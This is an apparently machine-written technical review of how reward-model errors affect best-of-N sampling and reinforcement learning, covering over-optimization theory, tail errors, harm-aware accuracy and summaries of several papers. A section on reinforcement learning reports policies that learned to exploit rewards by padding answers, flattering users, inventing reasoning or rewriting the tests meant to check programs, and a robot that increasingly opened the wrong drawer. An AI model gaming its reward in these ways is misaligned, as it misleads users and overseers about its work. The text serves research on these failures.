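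Including ties in the loss pulls the scores of tied responses together, as *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) shows for DPO. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, reports that ordinary Bradley–Terry training often gave tied videos quite different scores. With ties in the loss, the score gaps between tied videos clustered near zero, while the gaps for clear wins stayed large. But including ties made only small and inconsistent differences in *RENEW* (2026), which trains models to predict what happens next in mazes and other puzzles.

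Two responses can also tie because they have different strengths. In image editing, one image may follow the instructions better while the other looks better. *EditReward* (2025) turns such a tie into two training pairs with opposite labels, one for each strength. In a reward model with only one overall score, the two labels would pull the gap between the images' scores toward zero.

*SoliReward* (2025) found that its reward model was more accurate when training included ties between two good videos but left out 150,000 ties between two bad ones. Annotators had judged each video separately for faults such as deformed bodies, so tied videos are not necessarily equal in quality, whether both have faults or neither does. Viswanathan and colleagues found that current reward models score equally good answers differently, and training on ties between good responses can prevent this. But it also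 teaches the model to score an excellent response no higher than an acceptable one whenever the labels don't distinguish them.

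## Why do errors at the top count most once a policy is optimized?

A reward model's mistakes about its highest-scoring responses have little effect when the policy rarely produces those responses. Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning make them more common, so the same mistakes then determine what users see. For best-of-N sampling, and for training that reaches its exact optimum, the harm from an error depends on how high the predicted reward is and how much true reward the policy loses at that level. Real training can stop well short of the optimum, in which case errors in the middle of the predicted reward range can matter too.

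### How best-of-N sampling weights the response curve

The response curve Q(u) gives the average true reward at each rank u by predicted reward. If a developer draws N responses, their ranks are N independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest rank is below u only if all N are, which has probability u^N. The derivative, N·u^(N−1), is the probability density of the selected response's rank. Averaging the response curve with this weight gives the true reward of best-of-N sampling:

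V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × N·u^(N−1) du.

Khalaf and colleagues derived this framework and used it to study over-optimization. The weight concentrates quickly at the top as N grows. Half of it lies above the 93rd percentile when N is 10, and above roughly the 99th when N is 64.

Suppose true reward is uniform between 0 and 1, so that a response's true reward is the share of the base policy's responses that it beats. A scorer that ranks everything correctly has Q(u) = u, so V(N) = N/(N + 1). The table compares this scorer with four faulty ones.

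| Scorer | Pairs in the right order | N = 10 | N = 25 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0.909 | 0.962 | 0.990 |
| Top tenth in random order | 99.5% | 0.904 | 0.944 | 0.950 |
| Top tenth reversed | 99% | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.910 |
| Bottom tenth reversed | 99% | 0.909 | 0.962 | 0.990 |
| Bottom nine tenths reversed | 19% | 0.652 | 0.902 | 0.990 |

With the top tenth reversed, true reward peaks at N = 25 and then falls toward 0.90, the true reward of the response that this scorer ranks first. Reversing the bottom tenth lowers true reward by less than a hundred-billionth at N = 10. The two faulty scorers have the same ranking accuracy, and at N = 2 both lower true reward by about 0.0003, so the difference between them comes entirely from stronger selection.

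The scorer that puts the top tenth in random order is closest to the suspected pattern, because it keeps every worse response out of the top tenth but can't rank the responses inside it. Its true reward levels off at 0.95 rather than falling. True reward falls only if a reward model scores worse responses above better ones near the top, and failing to distinguish good responses isn't enough.

The last scorer gets four out of five pairs wrong, but at N = 100 it performs almost as well as the correct one. With N between 2 and 5, it does worse than picking a response at random. So ranking accuracy is a poor guide to results unless we also know where the errors are and how strongly the developer will optimize. This may help explain why *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) finds only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, and finds that similarly accurate reward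 models produce different policies.

How far up the ranking an error must be to matter also depends on N. *Whether or Where?* proves that changing the response curve only in the top share δ of responses changes V(N) by at most

(range of true reward) × (1 − (1 − δ)^N).

For errors in the top thousandth, the limit is 1% of the range at N = 10 and 63% at N = 1,000. A developer who tests a reward model with ten samples per prompt could easily miss a fault that dominates the results when there are a thousand samples per prompt.

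Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, true reward has at most one turning point as N increases. This is too strong. Suppose Q(u) is 1 for ranks between 0.5 and 0.9 and for ranks above 0.999, and 0 everywhere else. True reward then rises to 0.61 at N = 3, falls to 0.05 at N = 45 and climbs back to 0.63 at N = 1,000. *Whether or Where?* proves the weaker result that V(N) has no more turning points than the response curve.

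Khalaf and colleagues simulated a reward model that is wrong only about its highest-scoring responses. They generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt from a summarization dataset and scored them with a trained reward model. They defined the true reward as equal to the score, except among the highest-scoring responses, where it fell as the score rose. With the error confined to the top 5%, they compared ordinary best-of-N with a softer rule that picks among the N responses at random but favors high scores. Once tuned, the softer rule gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N when N was about 50 or more. Because the researchers built the error in, the experiment shows how much it could reduce true reward but not how often real reward models have it.

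### Training with a KL penalty

Zhang and colleagues derived a similar result for the exact solution of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which weights each response by e^(r/β). Let f be the function that turns true reward into predicted reward, and suppose both are uniform between 0 and 1. Theorem 1 in *Chasing the Tail* gives the optimized policy's average true reward as

∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) × e^(u/β) du / [β × (e^(1/β) − 1)].

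Here f⁻¹(u) is the true reward of a response with predicted reward u, so it plays the same role as Q(u). The denominator makes the weights add up to one. Because true reward is uniform, the result is also the policy's win rate against a random response from the base policy. The theorem also shows that the KL divergence depends only on β. An error in the reward model therefore changes the true reward the policy gets at a given divergence, but not the divergence itself.

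With β = 0.1, the top tenth of responses by predicted reward makes up 63% of the optimized policy's output, and the bottom tenth makes up 0.008%. Reversing the order of true rewards within the top tenth lowers the policy's average true reward from 0.900 to 0.890, while doing the same in the bottom tenth lowers it by about a millionth. With β = 0.01, the reversal in the top tenth lowers the average from 0.990 to 0.910, and best-of-N sampling with N = 100 gives the same drop.

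The results match because the two weights have almost the same shape. Close to u = 1, the best-of-N weight is approximately N × e^(−(N−1)(1−u)), an exponential in which N − 1 replaces 1/β. Khalaf and colleagues made the match closer by choosing N at random, as one plus a Poisson random number. With uniform predicted rewards, their method's KL divergence is at most 0.007 higher than the exact solution's at the same average predicted reward.

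Zhang and colleagues calculated how the win rate changes with the KL divergence for several kinds of error. A reward model that is inaccurate at high rewards can look acceptable when the divergence is small, but its win rate drops as the divergence grows. One that ranks only the top 10% of responses correctly quickly approaches the best possible win rate at moderate divergence. If it ranks the top 40% correctly, the win rate is nearly optimal even in the worst case. They conclude that over-optimization comes mainly from inaccuracy in the high-reward region, and that ranking high-quality responses accurately is enough to guide training.

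That conclusion depends on the top 10% of responses by predicted reward also being the top 10% by true reward, as they are in these examples. The reward model has then already separated them perfectly from everything worse, so ranking the top correctly includes identifying every bad response that might otherwise be ranked there.

Zhang and colleagues say the damaging errors are on responses with high true reward, but the exponential weight in their formula depends on predicted reward. The two descriptions agree when the reward model only reorders responses within the top tenth, but not when it gives a terrible response a high score.

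### What the theorem assumes

The function f gives two responses with the same true reward the same score, but Viswanathan and colleagues found that real reward models score equally good answers to the same question differently. If responses with the same predicted reward differ in quality, Q(u) can replace f⁻¹(u), and the formula still holds on average. It therefore also covers noise and preferences for irrelevant features such as length.

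The assumption that predicted rewards are uniformly distributed matters more. Raw scores from a Bradley–Terry reward model are rarely uniform, and the weight the optimized policy gives a response depends on its score, not its rank. If the reward model gives its best responses almost identical scores, the optimized policy produces them in nearly the same proportions as the base policy, and errors in their order do little harm. If a few responses score far above the rest, they can make up most of its output even with a fairly strong penalty. Using a response's rank as its reward, as Balashankar and colleagues do, makes the assumption approximately true.

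The assumption that true reward is uniform also affects how serious an error looks, because it makes a move from the 90th percentile to the 100th equal to a move from the bottom to the 10th. A capable policy may produce many responses that are nearly as good as its best. In the earlier example, where the shortfall from a perfect answer follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, every response in the top tenth is within 0.105 of perfect, while those in the bottom tenth fall short by at least 2.3. Reversing the order of the top tenth lowers the win rate as much as before, but a user might hardly notice the difference.

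Finally, the formula describes a policy that has reached the exact optimum. With β = 0.01, that policy would draw half of its output from the top 0.7% of the base policy's responses. Training has to find those responses by sampling and then make them common through many small updates. Whether training reaches the optimum depends partly on the scores of responses ranked far below the top.

### How middling scores can stall training

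Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied this process by following how each response's probability changes during policy gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. The policy turns a number for each response, called a logit, into a probability, and a higher logit means a higher probability. In the simplest version, where an update for one response has no direct effect on the logits of others, the logit changes at the rate

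probability of the response × (its predicted reward − the policy's average predicted reward).

Suppose the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all the others have −1. At the start, the policy gives the best response 1% of the time, the mediocre one 50% of the time and the others 49% of the time, for an average reward of −0.08. The logit of the mediocre response rises at 0.50 × 0.88 = 0.44, and that of the best response at 0.01 × 1.08 = 0.011. The mediocre response gains about 40 times as fast because the policy already produces it often.

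The policy may soon produce almost nothing but the mediocre response. Its average reward is then close to that response's score of 0.8, so the mediocre response has almost no advantage left, and the best response is too rare to have much influence. Training stalls even though every score is correct. Shang and colleagues proved that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre response a score of −1 would avoid the delay, because the policy would move directly toward the best response.

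They use this analysis to sort errors by their effect on training:

| Error in the predicted reward | Effect |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy may drift toward it |
| A bad but common response gets a middling score | Harmful: training may stall around it |
| A wrong score is below the policy's initial average | Usually harmless, unless the response is the best one |
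| A response that the policy almost never produces gets a wrong score | Harmless unless training is long |
| A mediocre but common response gets a low score | Can help by preventing a stall |

Errors matter most at the top, and the second row is the main exception. At the exact optimum with β = 0.1, a response in the middle of the range has less than 1% of the weight of one at the top, but during training it can slow the policy's improvement for a long time if the policy produces it often at the start.

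The fourth row also limits the argument about the top of the range. Responses with extreme scores tend to be rare under the base policy, so they have little influence on early updates. But this guarantee becomes much weaker as training continues, because the initial probability below which a response counts as safe shrinks exponentially with training time. A policy trained for long enough can still learn to exploit a rare error.

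The proof of a long stall assumes a simplified policy, a single prompt, exact gradients, and a mediocre response that makes up more than 80% of the initial output. The result can change if the mediocre response resembles the best one, because making the mediocre one more common can then make the best one more common too. Good and excellent answers to the same question probably share many features, so a stall seems more likely at a stock refusal than at a merely good answer.

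Shang and colleagues also found the effect in a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained on prompts with two added requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half credit for each requirement, while the other gave credit only when the response met both. If the model initially met one requirement much more often than the other, half credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the stricter reward could teach both. When it initially met the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work.

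In some cases with one easy and one hard requirement, however, the model learned both quickly with half credit but failed to learn them with the stricter reward. The policy's initial success rate on each requirement is therefore not enough to predict which reward will work better.

### Counting only errors likely to do harm

Ranking accuracy gives every wrongly ordered pair the same weight, so Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware version. It does not penalize a wrong ranking if every response that should have ranked below the preferred one has a predicted reward below the policy's average. Such responses generally don't become more common during training. If the preferred response was mediocre, giving it a low score might even help.

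Two reward models with the same ordinary accuracy can therefore have different harm-aware accuracies, and one reward model's harm-aware accuracy can differ between policies. An error on a response that scores above a weak policy's average may not count for a stronger policy with a higher average. A developer has to sample responses from the policy to calculate harm-aware accuracy, but this takes little compute compared with training the policy.

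Shang and colleagues tested harm-aware accuracy on four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained each one separately with 13 reward models and measured how much its true reward improved, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, and selecting the reward model that scored highest on it usually lost less of the possible gain. Giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to produce did not consistently help.

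Even the better measure was a weak predictor of improvement. Its rank correlation stayed below 0.4, and in some settings the correlations were negative. With only 13 reward models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be clearly different from zero, so the measure's advantage over ordinary accuracy on any one language model could be due to chance. The advantage is more convincing because it recurred on a second set of prompts, with a different reward model as the true reward, and with a GPT model as the judge.

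Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted improvement much less well than accuracy on examples from the policy's own training prompts. Shang and colleagues also point out that a ranking gives only coarse information about the true reward.

### Scores that are too high or too low

A reward model can misrank a pair by scoring the worse response too high or the better one too low. Both mistakes have the same effect on ranking accuracy, but they affect an optimized policy very differently. The table compares two scorers in the earlier example with uniform true reward. One moves the worst 1% of responses to the top of the ranking, and the other moves the best 1% to the bottom. Both leave the remaining responses in order.

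| Scorer | Pairs in the right order | N = 10 | N = 25 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst hundredth scored highest | 98% | 0.823 | 0.749 | 0.366 |
| Best hundredth scored lowest | 98% | 0.899 | 0.952 | 0.980 |

If the reward model ranks the worst responses highest, best-of-N does worse than choosing at random once N reaches 69. The developer loses only 0.01 when the model ranks the best responses lowest, because the next-best responses are nearly as good.

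Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, found a similar difference in practice. Their reward model had five outputs, each scoring the response separately. They trained one policy on the lowest of the five scores and another on the highest, then tested both on 16 benchmarks covering skills such as reasoning and arithmetic. The policy trained on the lowest score did better on 12 of them. On some tasks, the policy trained on the highest score improved faster at first but gradually declined over the 1,000 training steps, while the other policy generally improved more steadily. A policy trained on the average of the five scores gave results in between and also tended to decline late in training.

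Yan and colleagues suggest that a prompt often has several good answers, so a policy that misses one can still find another, while a policy led toward bad answers may keep exploiting the reward model's error. If so, missing good answers should no longer be the less harmful error when good answers are scarce. If only 1% of a policy's answers to a mathematics problem are correct and the reward model scores those lowest, a developer using best-of-N will almost never get a correct answer.

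Taking the lowest of five scores penalizes a response more when its scores vary more, while taking the highest favors such responses. The result therefore supports caution about uncertain responses in particular. It isn't a clean test of scores that are too low in general, since lowering every score by the same amount would have no effect on training. The evidence is also limited. If the two methods were equally good and the benchmarks independent, the lowest score would still win on at least 12 of the 16 benchmarks about 4% of the time.

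### Which disagreements remain

Touvron and colleagues state that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving Llama 2-Chat. This appears to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who emphasize distinguishing excellent responses from great ones. The Llama 2 team doesn't report an experiment that isolates the effect, but the examples above show why the claim could be true. When the worst hundredth of responses score highest, most of the wrongly ordered pairs differ greatly in quality, and the average quality of the selected response falls by 0.62 at N = 100. Reversing the top tenth affects only pairs that differ by less than 0.1, and average quality falls by 0.08.

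Most of the contradiction disappears when the errors are sorted by predicted reward. A bad response with the highest score, like D in the sky example, is an error at the top. Whenever it is paired with a good response, the reward model ranks two clearly different responses in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives this error a large weight, Shang and colleagues list it as harmful, and Yan and colleagues would class it as a score that is too high.

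But errors on pairs with very different true rewards don't always matter most. The scorer that reverses the bottom nine tenths puts responses with a true reward near 0 above others near 0.9, yet it loses almost no true reward at N = 100 because it still ranks all of those responses below the top tenth. It ranks only 19% of pairs correctly, so a more accurate reward model need not produce a better policy. Touvron and colleagues expected that, other things being equal, improving the reward model would directly improve the chat model. That holds only if the improvement affects responses that optimization makes common.

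When responses are sorted by true reward, poor ranking of the good ones can do only limited harm by itself. Suppose every response in a reward model's top tenth is also in the true top tenth. Even if the model orders those responses badly, strong optimization will still give a win rate of at least about 90% against the base policy. The win rate can fall further only if the model fails to recognize a worse response and gives it a high score.

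The disagreement about middling scores remains whichever way the errors are sorted. When a bad but common response gets a middling score, the error is in the middle of the predicted-reward range and has almost no weight at the exact optimum. Shang and colleagues show that such an error can still keep training from reaching that optimum. A developer using best-of-N with a large N can mostly ignore these errors, because selection from a fixed policy can't stall. But a developer who trains a policy for a few hundred steps may need to correct them before the scores of the very best responses make any difference.

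## When does stronger selection make the chosen response worse, and how often does it happen?

Stronger selection makes the chosen response worse when bad responses make up a growing share of those with the highest predicted rewards. In the best available count, of best-of-N sampling on problems with checkable answers, this happened in fewer than one in ten combinations of task and reward model. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further than sampling can, and the evidence there is less reassuring.

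### Replacing human judges with a larger model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges so that they could track true reward during optimization. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimized policies against the smaller models. As optimization continued, the gold model's score rose and then fell, while the reward predicted by the smaller models kept rising.

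Simple curves fit the gold score well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, the curves are

best-of-N sampling: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d).

Here α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly it disappears. Both values depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using results up to N = 1,000 and found that it also predicted results up to N = 60,000.

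The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For best-of-N, the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which grows slowly with N. If the gold score peaked at a divergence of 4, or about 150 samples, it would not return to its starting level until about 24 million samples. Reinforcement learning can pass its peak more easily. Without a KL penalty, its divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps.

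Reinforcement learning also needed a much larger divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so divergences aren't directly comparable between the two methods. Their gold scores were more alike at the same predicted reward, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

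Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

The main weakness of this design is that the gold model is also an imperfect reward model, so mistakes that both models share go undetected, as in Anthropic's split-data test.

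Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the gain in gold score is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of ln M and K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. It implies that a developer should let the divergence grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Increasing the data from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the maximum gain by only about 25%.

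Their theory treats the true reward of every response as independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalize from one response to another, so it is a little surprising that the formula fits so well. The formula also levels off instead of falling, so it can suggest when further optimization stops helping but can't explain why it would do harm.

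Methods such as DPO, which use no separate reward model, also over-optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline in win rate.

### Which errors cause a decline

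Ordinary random noise can't explain why the gold score fell. Gao and colleagues point out that if true reward and error are independent and normally distributed, average true reward always rises with predicted reward. The noisy scorer simulated earlier showed the same pattern.

*Whether or Where?* analyzes other kinds of error, assuming that predicted reward equals true reward plus an independent error and that true reward is bounded above and below. As N grows, the winning response's predicted reward becomes more extreme. Its true reward then depends on whether such a prediction is more likely to come from a high true reward or a large error.

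Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, with a true reward of 1, and the rest are wrong, with a true reward of 0. The table shows the chance that an answer with a given score is correct.

| Distribution of the error | Score of 2 | Score of 4 | Score of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 97% | 99.99% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 71% | 60% |

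A wrong answer needs an error of 4 to score 4, while a correct one needs an error of only 3. Under the normal distribution, an error of 4 is 33 times rarer than an error of 3, and an error of 10 is 13,000 times rarer than an error of 9, so a high score is strong evidence of a correct answer. The Laplace distribution has tails that shrink exponentially, so adding a point to an error makes it 2.7 times rarer, however large it already is. Student's t distribution has heavy tails, where an error of 10 is only 1.5 times rarer than an error of 9, so a very high score is only weak evidence of a correct answer.

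With normal errors, best-of-N therefore keeps improving toward the best possible response. With Laplace errors, it levels off above the base policy's average, and with heavy-tailed errors, it eventually falls back to that average. In the example with Student's t errors, the best choice is N = 11. Laplace-like errors could also produce a plateau like the one Fu and colleagues found at high preference scores.

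The researchers checked these predictions in simulations with N up to 512. When the errors had very heavy tails, true reward rose and then fell as N increased, even if the scores correlated strongly with it. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the best N from 12 to 32 and made the later loss about 40% smaller, so a more accurate reward model delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Mixing a small share of heavy-tailed errors with normal ones eventually has the same effect, but it takes more samples to appear.

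A KL penalty does not reliably prevent the problem either. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024) proved that with heavy-tailed error, some policies can reach arbitrarily high predicted reward while being no better than the base policy. Suppose that one response in 100 million mistakenly gets a score of 10,000. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time gains about 100 in average predicted reward, at a KL divergence of only 0.13. Its other responses are the same as before, so true reward hardly changes. If the scores instead had an exponential tail with an average of 1, giving the highest-scoring one in 100 million responses 1% of the time would gain only about 0.2.

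Kwa and colleagues proved that when error is light-tailed, policies optimized under weaker penalties can achieve arbitrarily high true reward. They also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, which makes the catastrophic case less likely for those models. However, they warn that future sources of reward may have heavier tails.

### Errors that are larger for bad responses

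Even when a reward model's errors have light tails, stronger selection can make the chosen response worse if the errors are larger for bad responses than for good ones. *Whether or Where?* proves this for normal errors whose spread depends on true reward. Almost all responses with extreme scores come from the quality level with the largest error spread, whatever that level's average score. If the worst responses have the largest error spread, the quality of the response chosen by best-of-N approaches the worst possible as N grows, which is worse than choosing at random.

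In simulations where errors grew as quality fell, true reward peaked and then declined in four of six settings, with peaks at N = 4, 6, 12 or 32. The largest decline was 1.94 on a scale 3.46 wide. In one of these four settings, the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

When the researchers made errors larger for good responses instead, true reward kept rising up to N = 512 in all six settings. Larger errors for bad responses often made strong selection harmful, so a developer worried about declines should pay particular attention to how widely the scores of bad responses vary.

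Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, apply similar reasoning to problems with right and wrong answers. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. With few samples, the result depends mostly on which kind of answer scores higher on average. With many samples, it depends on which kind has more extreme high scores. If both sets of scores are normal, there are four main patterns:

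| Higher average score | Larger spread | Effect of increasing N |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Accuracy rises |
| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Accuracy rises, then falls |
| Incorrect answers | Correct answers | Accuracy falls, then rises |
| Incorrect answers | Incorrect answers | Accuracy falls |

To estimate where the second pattern turns, Yano and colleagues approximate the highest of N normal scores as the mean plus the standard deviation times √(2 ln N). Setting the two maxima equal gives

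turnover N = exp[(mean gap)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

If correct answers score 1 point higher on average than incorrect ones, and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for incorrect ones, the chosen response starts getting worse at about 260 samples. With half the difference in standard deviations, that point would be more than 4 billion samples.

The formula is only a rough guide, and it estimates when the highest incorrect score catches up, not when accuracy is best. It matched the best N well in the simulations by Yano and colleagues, but it does not in this example. If half of the policy's answers are correct, direct calculation gives:

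| Number of samples | 1 | 2 | 15 | 100 | 260 | 3,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the chosen answer is correct | 50% | 61% | 71% | 68% | 64% | 50% |

Best-of-N accuracy is highest at about 15 samples. By 260 samples it has lost a third of its gain, but it doesn't become worse than random choice until about 3,500.

Training a policy on the same scores with a KL penalty can also make it worse, even though normally distributed errors have light tails. As the penalty weight β decreases, the share of correct answers at the exact optimum would peak at 67% (β = 0.69), return to 50% (β = 0.345), and fall to 3% (β = 0.2). At β = 0.2, the policy would mostly give incorrect answers with scores around 8.5. Only about one incorrect answer in 25 billion scores that high under the base policy, so real training might never find such answers.

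### Measurements with 10,000 answers per problem

To see whether real scores follow these patterns, Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score a public collection of mathematics and programming answers. The collection contains 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. They give detailed statistics for three sets of mathematics answers, which makes 18 combinations of answer set and reward model. Correct answers had a higher average score than incorrect ones in all 18 combinations, and incorrect answers had a larger variance in 16. On individual problems, both were true about 71% of the time.

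If scores were normally distributed, accuracy on those 71% would eventually fall. But overall accuracy kept rising as N increased from 32 to 8,192 for all four reward models with full published results. For the strongest, a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, it rose from 33.5% to 39.5%.

One reason is that in 12 of the 18 combinations, the incorrect answers' scores had a longer tail below their center than above it. Much of their spread therefore came from answers with very low scores, which are never chosen. The turnover can also lie beyond any practical number of samples. With the same Skywork model and answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the published averages imply a turnover at roughly 125 samples on grade-school math problems but in the tens of thousands on harder ones.

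The benchmark's rising average accuracy also hides problems on which stronger selection makes the chosen answers worse. On the problems that Yano and colleagues classified as reward hacking, the Skywork model's accuracy fell from 15.7% at N = 32 to 4.9% at N = 8,192. If they chose these problems because accuracy fell, that choice explains some of the decline.

### How often the top of the ranking goes wrong

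The broadest count of how often stronger selection makes the chosen response worse uses answers from Preference Proxy Evaluations that were checked by a program. Four language models wrote the answers, which are grouped into pools of 32 responses by the same model to the same prompt. The prompts came from five existing tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, Python programming and following exact instructions. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* notes that many reward models chose worse programs as the number of responses to choose from grew.

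*Whether or Where?* examines the same pools for 13 trained reward models, which gives 65 combinations of task and reward model. For each combination, it compares the accuracy of the four highest-scoring responses with the average for all 32. The top four were less accurate than average in 6 of the 65 combinations, all on the programming test MBPP-Plus.

| Reward model on MBPP-Plus | Pairs in the right order | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 32 |
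|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |

Four of these models ordered fewer than half of the pairs correctly, and for them picking a program at random was the best strategy. Their errors extended below the top of the range. Only Eurus-7B showed a rise followed by a decline clearly larger than chance would explain. By that stricter definition, over-optimization occurred in 1 of the 65 combinations.

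Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as accuracy in the top eighth at predicting where a limit on N, chosen with half of the prompts, would improve results on the other half. The AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.972 for ranking accuracy and 0.983 for the top-eighth measure, a difference well within sampling error. In theory, a model with high ranking accuracy can still fail at the top, but in these data the models that failed there were also poor at ranking in general.

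The successful predictions used accuracy measured on the same task and the same language models' answers, so a good score on a general benchmark may not be enough. Even changing the language model could reverse the result. Among programs written by Llama-3-8B, the eighth that Eurus-7B scored highest were 13 points more accurate than average, but among programs written by Claude 3 Haiku, the highest-scored eighth were 12.7 points less accurate.

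The highest-scoring incorrect programs were typically about 13% longer than other incorrect programs. They more often had valid syntax, documentation and an explanation outside the code, but less often included examples or tests. A preference for length may have contributed to their high scores, because a baseline that favors longer answers chose the correct program in only 31% of MBPP-Plus pairs. The researchers did not alter the programs to test which features caused the high scores.

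The researchers also tested larger pools of 256 answers per problem, generated by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Four reward models scored the answers on two sets of mathematics problems, and none of the eight combinations showed a decline in accuracy larger than chance would explain. When the reward models saw only the answer, formatted as a user's message, one model lost 6 points of accuracy on one of the sets between N = 4 and N = 256. Hiding the question but keeping the normal chat format did not produce a clear decline. The unusual format may have caused the failure, so developers should check that they give a reward model text in its usual chat format.

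The failure rate of 6 in 65 may not hold more generally. Most of the 13 reward models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. All the tasks have checkable answers, so the result may not carry over to advice, essays or conversation. The benchmark also has few of the hardest problems, where a rare correct answer has to outscore many incorrect ones, because of how it selects its questions.

Most importantly, a pool of 32 samples can't show what happens with more. *Whether or Where?* proves that, for any finite pool, two reward models can give nearly identical results up to the pool's size even though one model's results fall back to the average with more samples. Yano and colleagues provide some evidence beyond 32 samples for mathematics and programming, where average accuracy was still rising at 8,192 samples.

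### Reinforcement learning

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) review many examples of policies that learned to exploit their reward by padding answers, flattering users, inventing reasoning or rewriting the tests meant to check a program. They argue that this follows naturally from compressing complex human goals into a simple score and then optimizing hard for it. A survey of reported cases can show how varied the failures are, but it can't give a failure rate, because researchers have less reason to report runs where nothing went wrong.

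*RewardBench 2* compares best-of-N with reinforcement learning across many reward models. For best-of-N, it uses 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT. The reward models' scores on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their choices on seven other tests.

The team used reinforcement learning to train the same language model with 17 of the reward models. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The weakest reward models gave worse results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all raised the average to about 60, so greater accuracy made little difference above a certain level.

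The exceptions were reward models that did not match the policy. Some started from a different model, such as Llama Instruct instead of Tulu, and others were trained on different prompts. Performance dropped significantly in these cases, and reward models with top benchmark scores often failed to improve the policy at all. This fits the argument about coverage, because the policy's responses would have been less similar to these reward models' training data. The experiment does not show how often policies get worse late in training, because the team reported only the best checkpoint from each run.

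Even when the average result improves, a particular kind of failure can become more common. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using a reward model called Robometer that scored each attempt from camera images. For comparison, they also trained the robot with the simulator's own record of whether it had completed the task.

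| Outcome | Before training | Trained with Robometer | Trained with the simulator's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the middle drawer | 17.2% | 27.4% | 31.1% |
| Fails and opens the wrong drawer | 14.1% | 25.0% | 15.7% |

Robometer distinguished successes from failures well overall, with an AUC of 0.850. Most failures were easy to spot because the robot had achieved very little. Between successes and wrong-drawer failures, the AUC was only 0.539, close to chance. Neither a standard accuracy check nor a check that the success rate was rising would have revealed the problem.

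The formula for optimization with a KL penalty explains why successes and wrong-drawer failures increased together. When optimization is weak, an outcome becomes more common if its average predicted reward is above the average for all attempts. On Robometer's scale from 0 to 1, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. The many attempts in which the robot did almost nothing lowered the overall average, so wrong-drawer failures could become more common without outscoring successes.

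Luo and colleagues applied this reasoning to a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. The untrained robot mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the right cube. The team used the scores of the untrained robot's attempts to predict that training would increase decoy stacking in one of three arrangements. Decoy stacking rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

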